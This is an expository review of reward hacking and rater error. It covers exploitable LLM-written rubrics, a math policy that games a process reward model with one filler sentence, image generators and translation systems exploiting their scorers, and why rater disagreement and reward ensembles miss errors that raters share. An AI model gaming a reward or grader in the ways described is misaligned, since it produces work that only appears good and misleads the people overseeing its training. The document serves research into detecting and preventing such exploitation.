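A rubric can also give points for something that is wrong. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for this in rubrics written by language models. They used 169 questions, each of which calls for a firm conclusion that its closed set of documents doesn't support. A certificate hidden from the model writing the rubric lists what an honest answer may and may not claim.

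One question asks for a single probability, to one decimal place, that the drug ivermectin prevents certain Covid-19 outcomes. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence on hospital patients. A Claude Sonnet model wrote a rubric that gives 20 of its 100 points for the answer 0.0%, on the grounds that no trials exist, and 15 more for not hedging. An answer of 0.0% scored 100, while an honest answer explaining that the documents give no such probability scored 36. The judge applied the rubric as written, and the mistake is in the rubric, which treats a lack of trials as proof that the drug never works.

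To test a rubric, Claude Opus 5 read it and wrote an answer meant to score as highly as possible. Claude Haiku 4.5 graded this answer and a prepared honest one, and Opus 5 checked its own answer against the certificate. The rubric counted as exploited if the dishonest answer scored at least as well as the honest one. On 150 of the questions, between 8 and 26% of rubrics were exploited, depending on which of eleven models had written them. On 45 harder questions, chosen because rubrics from at least two of three reference models had failed on them, the range was 36 to 98%.

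Rubrics that followed the certificates were never exploitable on those 45 questions, so criteria can be written that resist this attacker. A general instruction to write such criteria is not enough. When the researchers told three models to make sure the rubric rewarded faithful use of the evidence, exploitation fell from 36% to 22%, from 42% to 36% and from 67% to 49%. Only the last drop is too large to easily attribute to chance.

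The percentages are uncertain because they depend on which model checks the answers. On the same 45 rubrics, with the same recorded attacks and scores, the exploited share was 33% with Opus 5 as the checker, 67% with Gemini 3.8 Flash and 76% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The other two checkers also flagged all 15 cases that Opus 5 flagged, but all three worked from the same certificates, and an audit found flaws in how some of the prepared honest answers matched their certificates.

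No policy was trained on these rubrics, and Opus 5 read the rubric, which a policy in training normally can't do. A policy may not need to, because the exploit here is to give the confident answer the question calls for, and many models would probably do that without seeing the rubric.

### Fluent steps taken for sound reasoning

A process reward model grades each step of a solution instead of only the final answer. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen policy on problems from AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition, with one of two process reward models as the only source of reward. Skywork's model estimates the chance that a solution will succeed, so they used its score for the last step. Qwen's reward model looks for the first error, so they used its lowest step score.

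With the Skywork scorer, the reward rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while the share of problems solved never got above 3 to 4%. With the Qwen scorer, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps, but the policy stopped solving any problems and learned to write only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." That sentence contains no mistake, so its lowest step score is perfect.

The Skywork policy still wrote full solutions, so Tiwari and colleagues tested how much of its reward depended on wording. On AIME 2025 problems, which the policy hadn't trained on, its average reward was 0.641, compared with 0.246 for the original model. Rewording its solutions without changing the mathematics cut the average to 0.472, removing 43% of the gain (0.169 of 0.395). The remaining 57% doesn't measure better reasoning either, since training had barely changed how many problems the policy could solve.

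Ordinary checks had given little warning. When the researchers reworded existing solutions, the scores from a larger Skywork scorer fell by only 0.02 on average, which suggests that style had little effect on them. The scorer was worse at detecting bad logic, and an invented assumption lowered a solution's score by only 0.15 on average. Part of the contrast with the trained policy may come from scorer size, because the policy trained against the 1.5-billion-parameter version and these checks used the 7-billion-parameter one.

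A deliberate attack on the scorers was also a misleading guide to how easily reinforcement learning could defeat them. The researchers searched for 100 tokens (short pieces of text) that would raise the score of a flawed solution. On new problems, these tokens raised the small Skywork scorer's average from 0.31 to 0.92. The same search failed against the Qwen scorer, but reinforcement learning defeated that scorer more easily than the Skywork one. The attack could only add text to a bad solution, so the bad steps remained and kept the lowest score down, whereas the policy could leave those steps out.

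Competition answers are about the best outside evidence available, but the experiment was a hard test. The policy could solve almost none of these problems at the start, so it had few correct solutions to learn from, and its accuracy might have stayed low under any reward. The same scorers might still help on problems the policy can sometimes solve.

### Attractive pictures of broken objects

Image scorers can also be exploited through surface appeal. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Janus-Pro against several frozen scorers. HPS predicts which images people will prefer, Grounding DINO detects whether the requested objects are present, and ORM judges whether the image matches the prompt. Training on HPS produced vivid, oversaturated pictures, while training on either of the others produced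 plain scenes centred on the objects. Whichever scorer was used, the researchers found faults such as misshapen tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

They then tested whether scorers can detect such faults, using 202 image pairs in which people had identified one image as sound and the other as flawed.

| Scorer | Sound image scores higher | Tie | Flawed image scores higher |
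|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 |
| Aesthetic Score | 84 | 0 | 118 |
| ImageReward | 133 | 7 | 62 |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 |

HPS did little better than chance, and Aesthetic Score, a common measure of beauty, more often scored the flawed image higher. Grounding DINO and ORM usually gave both images the same score. When their scores differed, they were right about three times in four, so they don't favour broken objects overall, but they give the generator little reward for avoiding them.

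This test shows that the scorers overlook faults, but not that training made faults more common. The best evidence for that comes from WISE, a benchmark on which GPT-4o grades the images, but the results depend on the size of the generator. After training on HPS, the 7-billion-parameter version rose from 0.55 to 0.65 for aesthetics but fell from 0.55 to 0.47 for realism and from 0.43 to 0.42 for consistency with the prompt. The 1-billion-parameter version improved on all three, perhaps because it started much lower and could still make easy gains. The evidence that training made images more appealing but less realistic therefore comes only from the larger model.

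*AutoRubric-T2I* (Kao, Huo and colleagues, 2026), from the same group at UCLA, trained a different generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with the newer HPSv3 as the reward. Given a prompt for a conical chef's hat hidden behind a spherical snowball, the trained generator added an unrequested person and still got a high score. Kao and colleagues found that scorers of this kind tend to overvalue bright light, strong contrast and human subjects.

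On UniGenBench++, a benchmark of how well images follow prompts, this training lowered the overall score from 61.0 to 58.8 for short prompts and from 64.0 to 62.6 for long ones. The score for following a requested style fell further, by 6 and 9 points, as would be expected if the generator had learned to produce one attractive look regardless of the prompt.

On TIIF, a second benchmark of prompt-following, scores rose instead, from 65.3 to 68.8 on short prompts and from 62.7 to 64.3 on long ones. The whole gain on long prompts came from a 20-point jump in drawing legible text, while the average of the other eight categories fell from 66.7 to 66.0. On short prompts, the average of those eight rose from 67.8 to 69.7, although four of them fell. Using HPSv3 as a reward evidently improved some abilities and harmed others. The study's human evaluation doesn't settle the matter, because its 30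 annotators judged only 20 prompts and it was designed to test the group's own rubric-based reward.

### Metrics that choose translations and then grade them

The best evidence from human raters comes from translation, and some of it predates the common use of these metrics to train language models. In *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues (2022) generated up to 200 candidate translations of each sentence and kept the one that scored highest on COMET-QE, a metric that needs no reference translation. They compared these translations with the system's ordinary output, using human ratings from 1 to 5 and COMET, a closely related metric that does use a reference.

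| Languages and text | COMET, baseline → selected | Human rating, baseline → selected |
|---|---|---|
| English–German, news | 0.580 → 0.601 | 4.28 → 4.19 |
| English–Russian, news | 0.536 → 0.621 | 3.62 → 3.25 |
| English–German, talks | 0.303 → 0.407 | 3.68 → 3.67 |
| English–French, talks | 0.481 → 0.555 | 3.92 → 3.63 |

In every row, COMET rose while the human rating fell, although the fall was negligible for the German talks. Annotators who marked individual errors in the news translations also found that selection increased major errors in German from 139 to 204 and critical errors in Russian from 49 to 80.

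Selecting by a metric didn't always do harm. In minimum Bayes risk decoding, the system uses the metric to score each candidate against the others as if they were reference translations, and keeps the one with the best average score. With COMET as the metric, this raised the human rating in three of the four settings, clearly for both sets of talks. The chosen candidate has to resemble the others, which probably screens out some of the oddities that a metric overrates when it scores each candidate alone.

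A metric that helped to produce a translation can no longer measure its quality fairly, even if it was used only to choose among candidates. Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) call this problem metric interference in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*. They used COMET to choose among 20 candidates from a strong translation model. From English to Chinese, the COMET score rose from 87.2 to 88.4, but the chrF score fell from 43.2 to 39.8 and the BLEU score from 44.5 to 40.2. These two older metrics count characters and words, respectively, shared with a reference translation.

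Those falls alone don't show that the translations got worse, since a good translation can use different words from the reference, and chrF agreed with human rankings much less often than COMET did. In the 2024 WMT evaluation, a system that used COMET in this way came first in all eleven language pairs in the automatic ranking, but human judges did not put it first in all of them. The automatic ranking combined two other neural metrics, MetricX and CometKiwi, rather than using COMET itself.

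Using a different metric for the final test, the usual precaution, wasn't enough here. Neural metrics tend to have similar architectures and train on similar human ratings, so they share errors. Pombal and colleagues found that, in comparisons involving the COMET-selected system, other leading neural metrics agreed with human rankings no better than COMET did. Their finding is somewhat more credible because several of them had helped to build COMET.

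LLM judges have the same problem. When Prometheus 2 chose among Chinese–English translations, the average score it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while COMET fell from 81.6 to 80.8 and chrF from 49.8 to 47.0.

The distortion was milder when a metric only filtered the training data. Models trained on filtered data usually beat those trained on a random sample by most measures, including chrF and BLEU, so much of that gain was probably real. The study didn't test reinforcement learning, where the metric affects every update. Still, a developer who trains on XCOMET, as Tencent did, should put little trust in a higher score on COMET or a related metric.

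### Docking scores that favour greasy molecules

Drug designers use docking programs to predict how tightly a molecule will bind to a protein. The programs need little compute, but they often overrate large, greasy molecules, which tend to stick to many proteins and dissolve poorly. Guo and Schwaller (2024), in *Directly Optimizing for Synthesizability in Generative Molecular Design using Retrosynthesis Models*, had a molecule generator called Saturn optimise only the docking score for the protein ClpP. After 10,000 evaluations, its best scores roughly matched those of four earlier methods, three of which had used 400,000. The top molecules were heavy, greasy and unlike real drugs, so Saturn's efficiency had mainly helped it exploit the docking program's error in fewer evaluations.

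This was a single run, meant as a demonstration, but the earlier methods had drifted in a similar direction. The table compares high-scoring molecules under different rewards. Drug-likeness is a standard index from 0 to 1, based on properties such as weight and greasiness. The last column gives the share of molecules that the planning program AiZynthFinder found a way to make.

| Reward | Molecular weight | Drug-likeness | Synthesis route found |
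|---|---|---|---|
| Docking only (earlier methods) | 458–549 | 0.22–0.45 | 0–65% |
| Docking and synthesis route (Saturn) | 408–442 | 0.36–0.52 | 77–90% |
| Docking, synthesis route, drug-likeness and simplicity (Saturn) | 368–383 | 0.67–0.79 | 82–91% |

The first row is only roughly comparable with the others, because the generators differ and Saturn had only 1,000 evaluations in these runs. The two Saturn rows are easier to compare. Adding drug-likeness and simplicity to the reward gave lighter, more drug-like molecules, but far fewer that docked well. An average run found 4 to 7 distinct high-scoring molecules, compared with 24 to 49 when the reward covered only docking and synthesis. Evidently, many of the molecules with good docking scores would have scored poorly on the other measures.

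All of these figures come from software, and Guo and Schwaller caution that a predicted route doesn't guarantee that a chemist can make the molecule. Low drug-likeness was useful evidence against the docking-only molecules because those generators weren't rewarded for raising it. Once drug-likeness is part of the reward, a high value is no longer independent evidence, just as COMET scores aren't a fair test of translations chosen using COMET. Checking those molecules would require a measurement that isn't part of the reward, ideally one made in a laboratory.

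## What disagreement between raters reveals and what it misses

Laboratory tests and human ratings are expensive, so people often check a score by asking another rater. If two raters grade the same quality and give different scores, at least one of them is wrong, but if they agree, they may have made the same mistake. Comparing raters can therefore expose some exploitation, but it can miss an exploited output that they all overrate.

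### Two panels of five raters

Afrin and Shihab define a panel's disagreement about an output as the average squared distance between each rater's score and the panel's mean score. Suppose that the shared error $c$ and the rater-specific errors $u_j$ are independent, that every $u_j$ has the same variance, and that the raters are equally generous overall. For a panel of $J$ raters, the variance of the error in the mean score and the expected disagreement are then

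$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar e) = \operatorname{Var}(c) + \frac{\operatorname{Var}(u)}{J} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{J-1}{J}\operatorname{Var}(u)$$

Averaging the raters' scores shrinks the rater-specific error but leaves all of the shared error. Disagreement measures only the rater-specific error, because a shared error moves every score and the mean by the same amount and so doesn't change the distances between them.

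The table compares two panels of five raters. Each rater has an error variance of 1, so all ten are equally accurate. The last two columns repeat the best-of-100 example, where the winner is now the candidate with the highest mean score from the panel.

| Panel | Shared variance | Specific variance | Disagreement | Error variance of the mean | Quality of the pick | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
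| Similar raters | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 1.85 | 1.55 |
| Varied raters | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 2.22 | 0.62 |

The varied raters disagree 4.5 times as much as the similar raters, yet their mean score has a third of the error variance. Anyone who chose the panel with more agreement would choose the worse one. The similar raters barely improve on a single rater, whose pick has a quality of 1.77.

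If $\rho$ is the average correlation between the raters' errors, a panel of $J$ raters is equivalent to $J/(1+(J-1)\rho)$ independent raters. That is 1.2 for the similar panel and 3.6 for the varied one. Adding raters to the similar panel hardly helps, since even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 1.25 independent raters.

Raters also disagree because some give higher scores overall than others, although these differences can't change which output scores highest. Anyone who uses disagreement as a warning sign should subtract them first.

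### Why the scores can't reveal a shared error

In the earlier example with two translations, the raters scored A at 0.83 and 0.67, and B at 0.78 and 0.82. A had a quality of 0.80 and B only 0.70, but a shared error in B's favour gave it the higher average. Now suppose that A's quality is 0.75, B's is 0.80, and the raters have no shared error. With the same individual quirks, they give the same four scores, so the scores can't distinguish the two cases. The raters agree more closely about B in both, even though B is overrated in the first case and is the better translation in the second.

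Afrin and Shihab prove that raters' scores alone can't separate quality from an error that all the raters share. If quality were higher by some amount on certain outputs and every rater's error were lower by the same amount, the scores would be identical. Adding raters doesn't help, because their errors could be shifted in the same way. Identifying a shared error requires either an outside measure of quality or an assumption about how the errors arise. Afrin and Shihab cite CARE (2026), a statistical method that relies on such assumptions and can separate quality from shared errors if they hold.

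An outside measure of quality, called an anchor, has errors too, and these look like errors shared by the whole panel. If a checker used as the anchor marks an answer 0.1 too low, all five raters appear to have overrated it by 0.1. A noisy anchor therefore makes the shared error look larger than it is, without changing how much the raters disagree.

A second anchor can correct this. Let $\bar e$ be the error in the panel's mean score, and let $\eta_1$ and $\eta_2$ be the errors of the two anchors. The researcher measures the panel's error against each anchor separately and calculates the covariance between the two sets of measurements:

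$$\operatorname{Cov}(\bar e - \eta_1,\ \bar e - \eta_2) = \operatorname{Var}(\bar e)$$

With two anchors, the anchors' errors do not bias the variance estimate if those errors are uncorrelated with each other and with the panel's errors. In a simulation where the true variance was 0.625, the estimate was 1.626 with one anchor whose error variance was 1, and 0.623 with two such anchors.

That condition is hard to meet. If both anchors make the panel's shared mistakes, those mistakes cancel out of both measurements. The correction would then estimate the similar panel's error variance as 0.04 instead of 0.84. Afrin and Shihab therefore recommend anchors that work in different ways, such as a program that checks the final answer and a judge that was not used in the reward.

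### Audits of real reward models

Afrin and Shihab also audited real reward models. In one audit, a panel of four models from three families scored 32 answers to each prompt, and a reward model from a fourth family served as the anchor. The panel was equivalent to about 1.5 independent raters. Compared with a single reward model, it reduced the overstatement of the winning answer from 1.19 to 0.80 for one generator and from 1.27 to 0.69 for another, in standardised units. The quality lost by not picking the best answer fell less, from 1.80 to 1.62 for the first generator and from 1.72 to 1.45 for the second.

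The figure of 1.5 is uncertain because the audit had only one anchor. Noise in the anchor would make the four models look more alike than they are, while mistakes the anchor shares with the models would make them look more independent.

Another audit compared two possible anchors, both reward models. Their rankings of answers had a correlation of 0.42 on school mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts, where they tended to prefer opposite answers. These two models therefore couldn't provide a credible two-anchor correction for open-ended writing, where no program can check the answer. Afrin and Shihab have so far validated the correction only in simulation.

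The cleanest audit used mathematics problems with known answers. Five reward models, alone and in every combination, chose among 32 answers to each of 120 problems. All five together chose a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than the models did on their own (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). The gain might be larger with a better generator, since only 3% of this one's attempts were correct and 59% of the problems had no correct answer among the 32.

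An attempt to turn the theory into a guarantee for this task failed because there was too little data. With 80 pairs of answers, the limit on the panel's error was too loose to rule anything out. A useful limit would have needed roughly 100,000 pairs.

### What held-out raters catch

A common check is to optimise against one rater and compare its scores with those of raters not used in the optimisation. How much this reveals again depends on how much error the raters share. Suppose one rater from either panel above picks the best of 100 outputs. On average, it overstates the winner's quality by 1.77. In the similar panel, the other raters share 1.42 of that overstatement, so their scores are only 0.35 lower, which reveals a fifth of the problem. In the varied panel, their scores are 1.60 lower, which reveals nine tenths of it.

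Renz and colleagues applied this check to drug design in *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization* (2019). They split data on which molecules act on a protein into two halves, trained a classifier on the first half, and had molecule generators optimise its score. They also scored the generated molecules with two control classifiers, one trained on the first half with a different random seed and one trained on the second half. The optimised score rose well above both control scores. A gap with the first control suggests that the generators exploited quirks of one fitted model, and any further gap with the second suggests that they also exploited quirks of its training data.

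Langevin and colleagues (2022) later attributed the gap to the classifiers rather than the generators, and found that it closed when the classifiers suited the data better. That seems plausible, because picking the highest-scoring molecules from an ordinary list would also favour the first classifier's errors. A control score can't reveal an error in the laboratory measurements that all the classifiers were trained on.

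In an early test on language models, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) trained several reward models and requested new human labels for the cases on which the models disagreed most. This worked no better than choosing cases at random, and disagreement was only weakly related to error. The paper suggested as one explanation that the reward models were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained language model.

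In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained five copies of the T5 language model at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed between copies of the same size. They then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model. The 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 outputs, they gave the highest score to different outputs more than half the time.

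As reinforcement learning trained a policy to summarise Reddit posts, the reward models increasingly disagreed about how to rank its summaries, especially when the KL penalty was weak. Reward models from different pretraining runs agreed least. One would expect this if the policy was exploiting errors specific to the reward model it was trained against.

Combining reward models from different pretraining runs helped, but the policies still found exploits that all the models rewarded. An assistant trained for helpfulness used lists in about half its answers, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries trained for overall quality doubled in length, while those trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. The researchers suggest that the reward models extrapolate in the same way on outputs far from their training data, so they still agree where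 they are least reliable. The study had no human ratings of the trained policies, so it doesn't establish how much each of these changes reduced quality.

When used as the reference rater, a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the reward detected less exploitation than PaLM 2, a language model not trained on that data. The shared training data apparently caused the larger model to miss some of the damage.

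More recent studies find that models from different developers also make correlated errors. Afrin and Shihab cite Kim and colleagues (2025), who found this across more than 350 language models, and Kohli (2026), who found that nine leading judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes. The formula above gives an average error correlation of about 0.44 for those nine judges.

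Chen (2026) proves that even an accurate average correlation between raters' errors doesn't determine how often all the raters are wrong together. Suppose three raters are each wrong half the time, and no pair's errors are correlated. If the number of wrong raters is always zero or two, they are never all wrong. If it is always one or three, they are all wrong a quarter of the time, and a policy that finds those cases gets the top score from all three raters.

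### Why ESG raters disagree

Credit ratings from different agencies have a correlation of about 0.99, but ESG ratings agree much less. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six agencies' ESG ratings of 924 companies in 2014 and found correlations between 0.38 and 0.71, with an average of 0.54. For governance ratings alone, the average was 0.30.

To find out why, they sorted the agencies' 709 indicators into 64 categories, estimated how each agency combines its categories into a rating, and divided the differences between the agencies' ratings into three parts.

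| Source of disagreement | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 56% | One agency judges labour practices by staff turnover, another by court cases |
| Scope | 38% | One agency covers lobbying and another doesn't |
| Weight | 6% | Both cover labour practices and lobbying, but one counts labour practices for more |

Getting the agencies to agree on weights would therefore achieve little. Part of the disagreement on measurement comes from what Berg and colleagues call a rater effect. A company that scores well with an agency in one category tends to score well with that agency in others. The rater effect explains 15% of the variation in category scores after controlling for the company and the category. If an agency's overall impression of a company is wrong, the mistake may affect many categories, and combining them into one rating won't cancel it.

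Raters can disagree without any of them being wrong. Kumar, Hiremath and colleagues argue in a commentary for the London School of Economics that ESG raters measure different things for different users, so there is no single target to check them against. In *The Market for ESG Ratings*, Azarmsa and Shapiro model two raters and two categories and find that investors learn most when each rater specialises in one category, which is also when the ratings disagree most. They therefore consider it more useful to know why raters disagree than whether they do.

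This argument fits differences in scope better than differences in measurement, which account for more than half of the total disagreement. It is also not a reason to average the ratings. An investor who cares only about pollution should use the agency that specialises in it, since averaging in a rating of labour practices would add error.

Incentives can cause disagreement too. In *The ESG Rating Game*, Duan, Song and colleagues (2026) model two agencies that know the same facts about each company. Both can gain market share by publishing ratings that depart from the facts, but one worries more about its reputation, so their ratings differ. Greenwashing by companies makes the departures larger. The model shows how this could happen but doesn't measure how common it is.

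Regulators could reduce disagreement by making agencies use the same method, but the agencies would then agree more because they made the same errors. Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) warn that requiring one method would lock in an imperfect measure and make it easier for companies to manipulate.

### Greenwashing and shared mistakes

Disagreement between raters might still be a sign of greenwashing. If a company's environmental reports are better than its conduct, a rater that relies on the reports should score it higher than one that measures emissions. But raters can also disagree about honest companies. Duan and colleagues cite a study by Christensen, Serafeim and Sikochi (2022) in which raters disagreed more about companies that disclosed more about ESG matters.

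*Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (Ashok Kumar and Sieradzki, 2026) shows that findings about greenwashing can depend on the rating used to measure it. The study covers 200 large European companies in energy, materials, industry and utilities. It measures greenwashing as a company's disclosure score minus its emissions performance, both standardised within each sector. With scores from CDP, an organisation that grades companies' climate disclosures, companies in a leading national share index appeared to greenwash more than others. This effect disappeared with an environmental score from the data provider LSEG. Companies that used more renewable energy appeared to greenwash less with either score.

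The study didn't test whether disagreement predicts greenwashing, but its method illustrates a difficulty with such a test. Emissions performance is the same in both versions of the measure, so subtracting one version from the other leaves only the difference between the two ratings:

$$\text{Gap}_{\text{CDP}} - \text{Gap}_{\text{LSEG}} = Z(\text{CDP}) - Z(\text{LSEG})$$

The raters' disagreement about a company therefore equals the disagreement between the two greenwashing estimates, and it doesn't show which estimate is right. A study that measures greenwashing with one of the ratings could find that disagreement predicts greenwashing only because both are calculated from that rating. A fair test would need evidence that uses neither rating, such as regulators' findings against companies.

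ESG raters may also share a mistake. In *Tilting the wrong firms?*, Bams and van der Kroft (2022) report that ratings from Refinitiv, MSCI and FTSE were all inversely related to companies' sustainable performance. They attribute this to promised improvements that companies failed to deliver for up to 15 years. If all three agencies gave credit for promises, comparing their ratings wouldn't reveal the mistake. The mistake would matter less to an investor who uses the ratings only to judge financial risk.

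### Two credit ratings instead of one

Before the 2008 crisis, investors treated agreement between credit agencies as reassuring. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, examined 2,790 CDOs, the pools of securities described earlier. Moody's and S&P agreed on an AAA rating for 96% of the capital in tranches that both rated and at least one rated AAA. Investors accepted lower yields on tranches that both agencies rated AAA, but these tranches defaulted more often than AAA tranches rated by only one agency.

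This result is hard to explain by rating shopping, in which an issuer asks several agencies for a rating and publishes only the most favourable. Shopping can inflate ratings even if every agency is unbiased. If two agencies make independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1, the higher of their two ratings overstates quality by 0.56 on average. But an issuer that publishes only one rating may be hiding a worse one, so under pure shopping, securities with two ratings should perform better than those with one.

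Griffin and colleagues favour another explanation, called catering, in which an agency relaxes its standards to match a more lenient competitor and keep the business. They obtained both agencies' model inputs for 716 CDOs. For the same CDO, the agencies' estimates of the chance of default differed by 30% on average, and their estimates of the correlation between defaults differed by 57%. These differences were not visible in the published ratings. When Moody's model allowed an AAA tranche 10% larger than S&P's did, S&P typically approved a tranche 7% larger than its own model supported. In the reverse case, Moody's approved a tranche 3.5% larger than its own model supported.

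Larger adjustments predicted later downgrades, which suggests that they usually made the ratings less accurate. An agency might still have had good reasons for adjusting, such as information that its model left out. The agency that judged a CDO's contents to be riskier also tended to downgrade it further. The disagreement between the models was useful information, but investors who saw only the matching AAA ratings didn't have it.

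In *The Credit Rating Crisis*, Benmelech and Dlugosz (2010) reached a different result for the securities inside CDOs. After controlling for the type of security and when it was issued, they found that securities with a single rating were 6.1 percentage points more likely to be downgraded than those with more, and 13.8 points more likely among AAA securities, which is what ratings shopping would produce. Without these controls the pattern was reversed, with agencies downgrading 13% of securities with one rating, 16% of those with two and 22% of those with three. Part of the 6.1-point difference may come from S&P's leniency, because S&P alone had rated 70% of the single-rated securities, and the ones it rated were the most likely to be downgraded.

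The two studies don't necessarily conflict. Only 35 of the more than 1,800 single-rated securities in Benmelech and Dlugosz's data were CDO tranches, so their result is weak evidence about CDOs. Their data also end in January 2008, before many of the downgrades. Shopping may have mattered more for ordinary mortgage securities and catering more for CDOs. Investors can't treat the number of ratings as a simple measure of safety in either case, because the issuer influenced which ratings appeared and perhaps the ratings themselves.

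### Does MSCI follow its competitors?

Berg and colleagues consider rating shopping less of a concern for ESG ratings because investors usually pay for them. An ESG agency could still move its ratings towards its competitors'. MIT Sloan's *Study suggests MSCI's ESG ratings favor stability over frequent updates* (2026) reports evidence that MSCI did this. The researchers reconstructed the ratings MSCI's published rules would have given and compared them with the ratings it issued between 2014 and 2022. They attributed the differences to MSCI's review committees. The committees' adjustments tended to be larger when a company's rating would otherwise have differed from a competitor's, and smaller when other raters disagreed with each other.

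To test whether MSCI and the competitor had only reacted to the same facts about a company, the researchers used the records of an agency that changed its method in 2020 and rewrote its past scores. MSCI's adjustments followed the original scores, not the rewritten ones, so the researchers conclude that MSCI was responding to the other agency's ratings.

MSCI denies this. It says its analysts have no access to competitors' ESG scores and that its ratings have some of the lowest correlations with those of other agencies. It also says the researchers couldn't fully reproduce its scoring and didn't account for a 2020 change to its method.

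The low correlations don't rule out copying, because MSCI's ratings could differ from others in general and still move towards them in the cases that its committees review. The test with rewritten scores is also inconclusive. The original scores reflected what was known and how raters judged companies at the time, while the rewritten ones came from a later method, so two agencies that used the same news and similar judgement could have produced the same pattern without copying. MSCI says it gives clients the scores from before committee adjustments, so researchers with access to those could repeat the test without reconstructing anything.

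If MSCI does follow its competitors in these cases, it would disagree with them less and would repeat their mistakes. An investor who sees MSCI and a competitor agree on a company would then have less than two independent opinions.

### When disagreement is informative

Disagreement is good evidence of error when the raters are trying to measure the same quality, they reached their judgements separately, and the party they rate did not choose which ratings to publish. To check how informative disagreement is for a particular panel, Afrin and Shihab recommend plotting it against error on a sample of outputs that have an independent anchor. Outputs with low disagreement and high error reveal mistakes that the whole panel makes.

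Whether disagreement still reveals exploits needs to be checked repeatedly during training. A policy trained on one rater's score tends to increase disagreement by exploiting that rater's quirks. If the reward is instead the panel's average score, an exploit that works on only one rater adds little to the reward, while one that works on every rater adds the full amount. Training then favours exploits that disagreement can't detect, so disagreement that was a reliable warning at the start may become unreliable later.

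A gap between the scores of a training judge and a stricter reference judge is hard to interpret at a single point in training, because the training judge may simply be more generous even if the policy has exploited nothing. The change in the gap over time is more informative. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, that judge and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both graded the policy's answers on a separate medical benchmark. The gap between their scores widened from 29 to 44 percentage points. Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell to about 28%, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%.

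A constant bias in either judge can't explain this, because it would shift that judge's whole curve by the same amount. A widening gap alone could have a cause other than exploitation. If the training judge gave two points for every point of real improvement and the reference judge gave one, the gap would grow as the policy got better. But both scores would then rise, so the fall in the reference score while the training score rises is stronger evidence of exploitation than the widening gap. In a parallel run on science questions, the reference score fell by more than 21 points from its peak.

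The reference judge's errors might also change during training, for example if it came to underrate a style that the policy had adopted. Yang and colleagues therefore examined the answers and the criteria for which the training judge gave undeserved credit. They found signs in both that the policy had learned to satisfy criteria with stock phrases and formats. But the two judges graded against the same rubrics, so comparing their scores can't detect a decline in qualities that the rubrics leave out.

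## Combining several fixed raters into one reward

A trainer can also lower the reward for outputs on which the raters disagree, or leave those outputs out of training. This limits how much a policy can gain from one rater's quirks, but it doesn't help with a mistake that all the raters make.

### Five rules applied to the same scores

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) compared the mean, the minimum and a penalty for spread. *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026) tested confidence weighting and a rule that drops outputs the raters disagree on. In the table, $s_j$ is rater $j$'s score for an output and $\bar s$ is the mean over $J$ raters.

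| Rule | Reward for an output |
|---|---|
| Mean | $\bar s$ |
| Minimum | $\min_j s_j$ |
| Spread penalty | $\bar s - \lambda\,\frac{1}{J}\sum_j (s_j-\bar s)^2$ |
| Confidence weighting | $\sum_j c_j s_j \,/\, \sum_j c_j$, with $c_j = 1/(1+v_j)$ |
| Dropping | $\bar s$ if the raters' spread is at most $\tau$, otherwise the average reward of the undisputed outputs for the same prompt |

Confidence weighting needs judges that output a probability for each possible rating. The score $s_j$ is the mean of that distribution and $v_j$ is its variance. On a scale from 1 to 5, a judge that puts all its probability on one rating has a confidence of 1. A judge split evenly between 1 and 5 has a confidence of 0.2, the minimum, so no judge can outweigh another by more than five to one.

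The spread used for dropping is the gap between the highest and lowest rating, divided by the length of the scale. In GRPO, an output that receives the average reward has an advantage of zero, so the update neither encourages nor discourages it.

In the made-up example below, three raters score four outputs from 1 to 5, with $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.3$. The confidence column assumes that each rater splits its probability between the two nearest whole ratings. Bold marks the winner under each rule.

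| Output | True quality | Ratings | Mean | Minimum | Spread penalty | Confidence | Dropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrated by one rater | 3.2 | 5.0, 3.3, 3.1 | **3.80** | 3.10 | 3.44 | **3.85** | dropped |
| Overrated by all three | 2.0 | 3.8, 3.7, 3.6 | 3.70 | **3.60** | **3.70** | 3.70 | **3.70** |
| Underrated by one rater | 4.2 | 4.3, 4.1, 2.4 | 3.60 | 2.40 | 3.24 | 3.63 | dropped |
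| Rated about right | 3.5 | 3.6, 3.5, 3.4 | 3.50 | 3.40 | 3.50 | 3.50 | 3.50 |

The mean picks the output that one rater greatly overrates. The minimum, the spread penalty and dropping disputed outputs all reject it, but they pick the output that every rater overrates, which is the worst of the four. Without that worst output, the minimum and the spread penalty would pick the one rated about right. Dropping disputed outputs would leave only one output, whose score would equal the group's average, so GRPO would get no training signal from the group.

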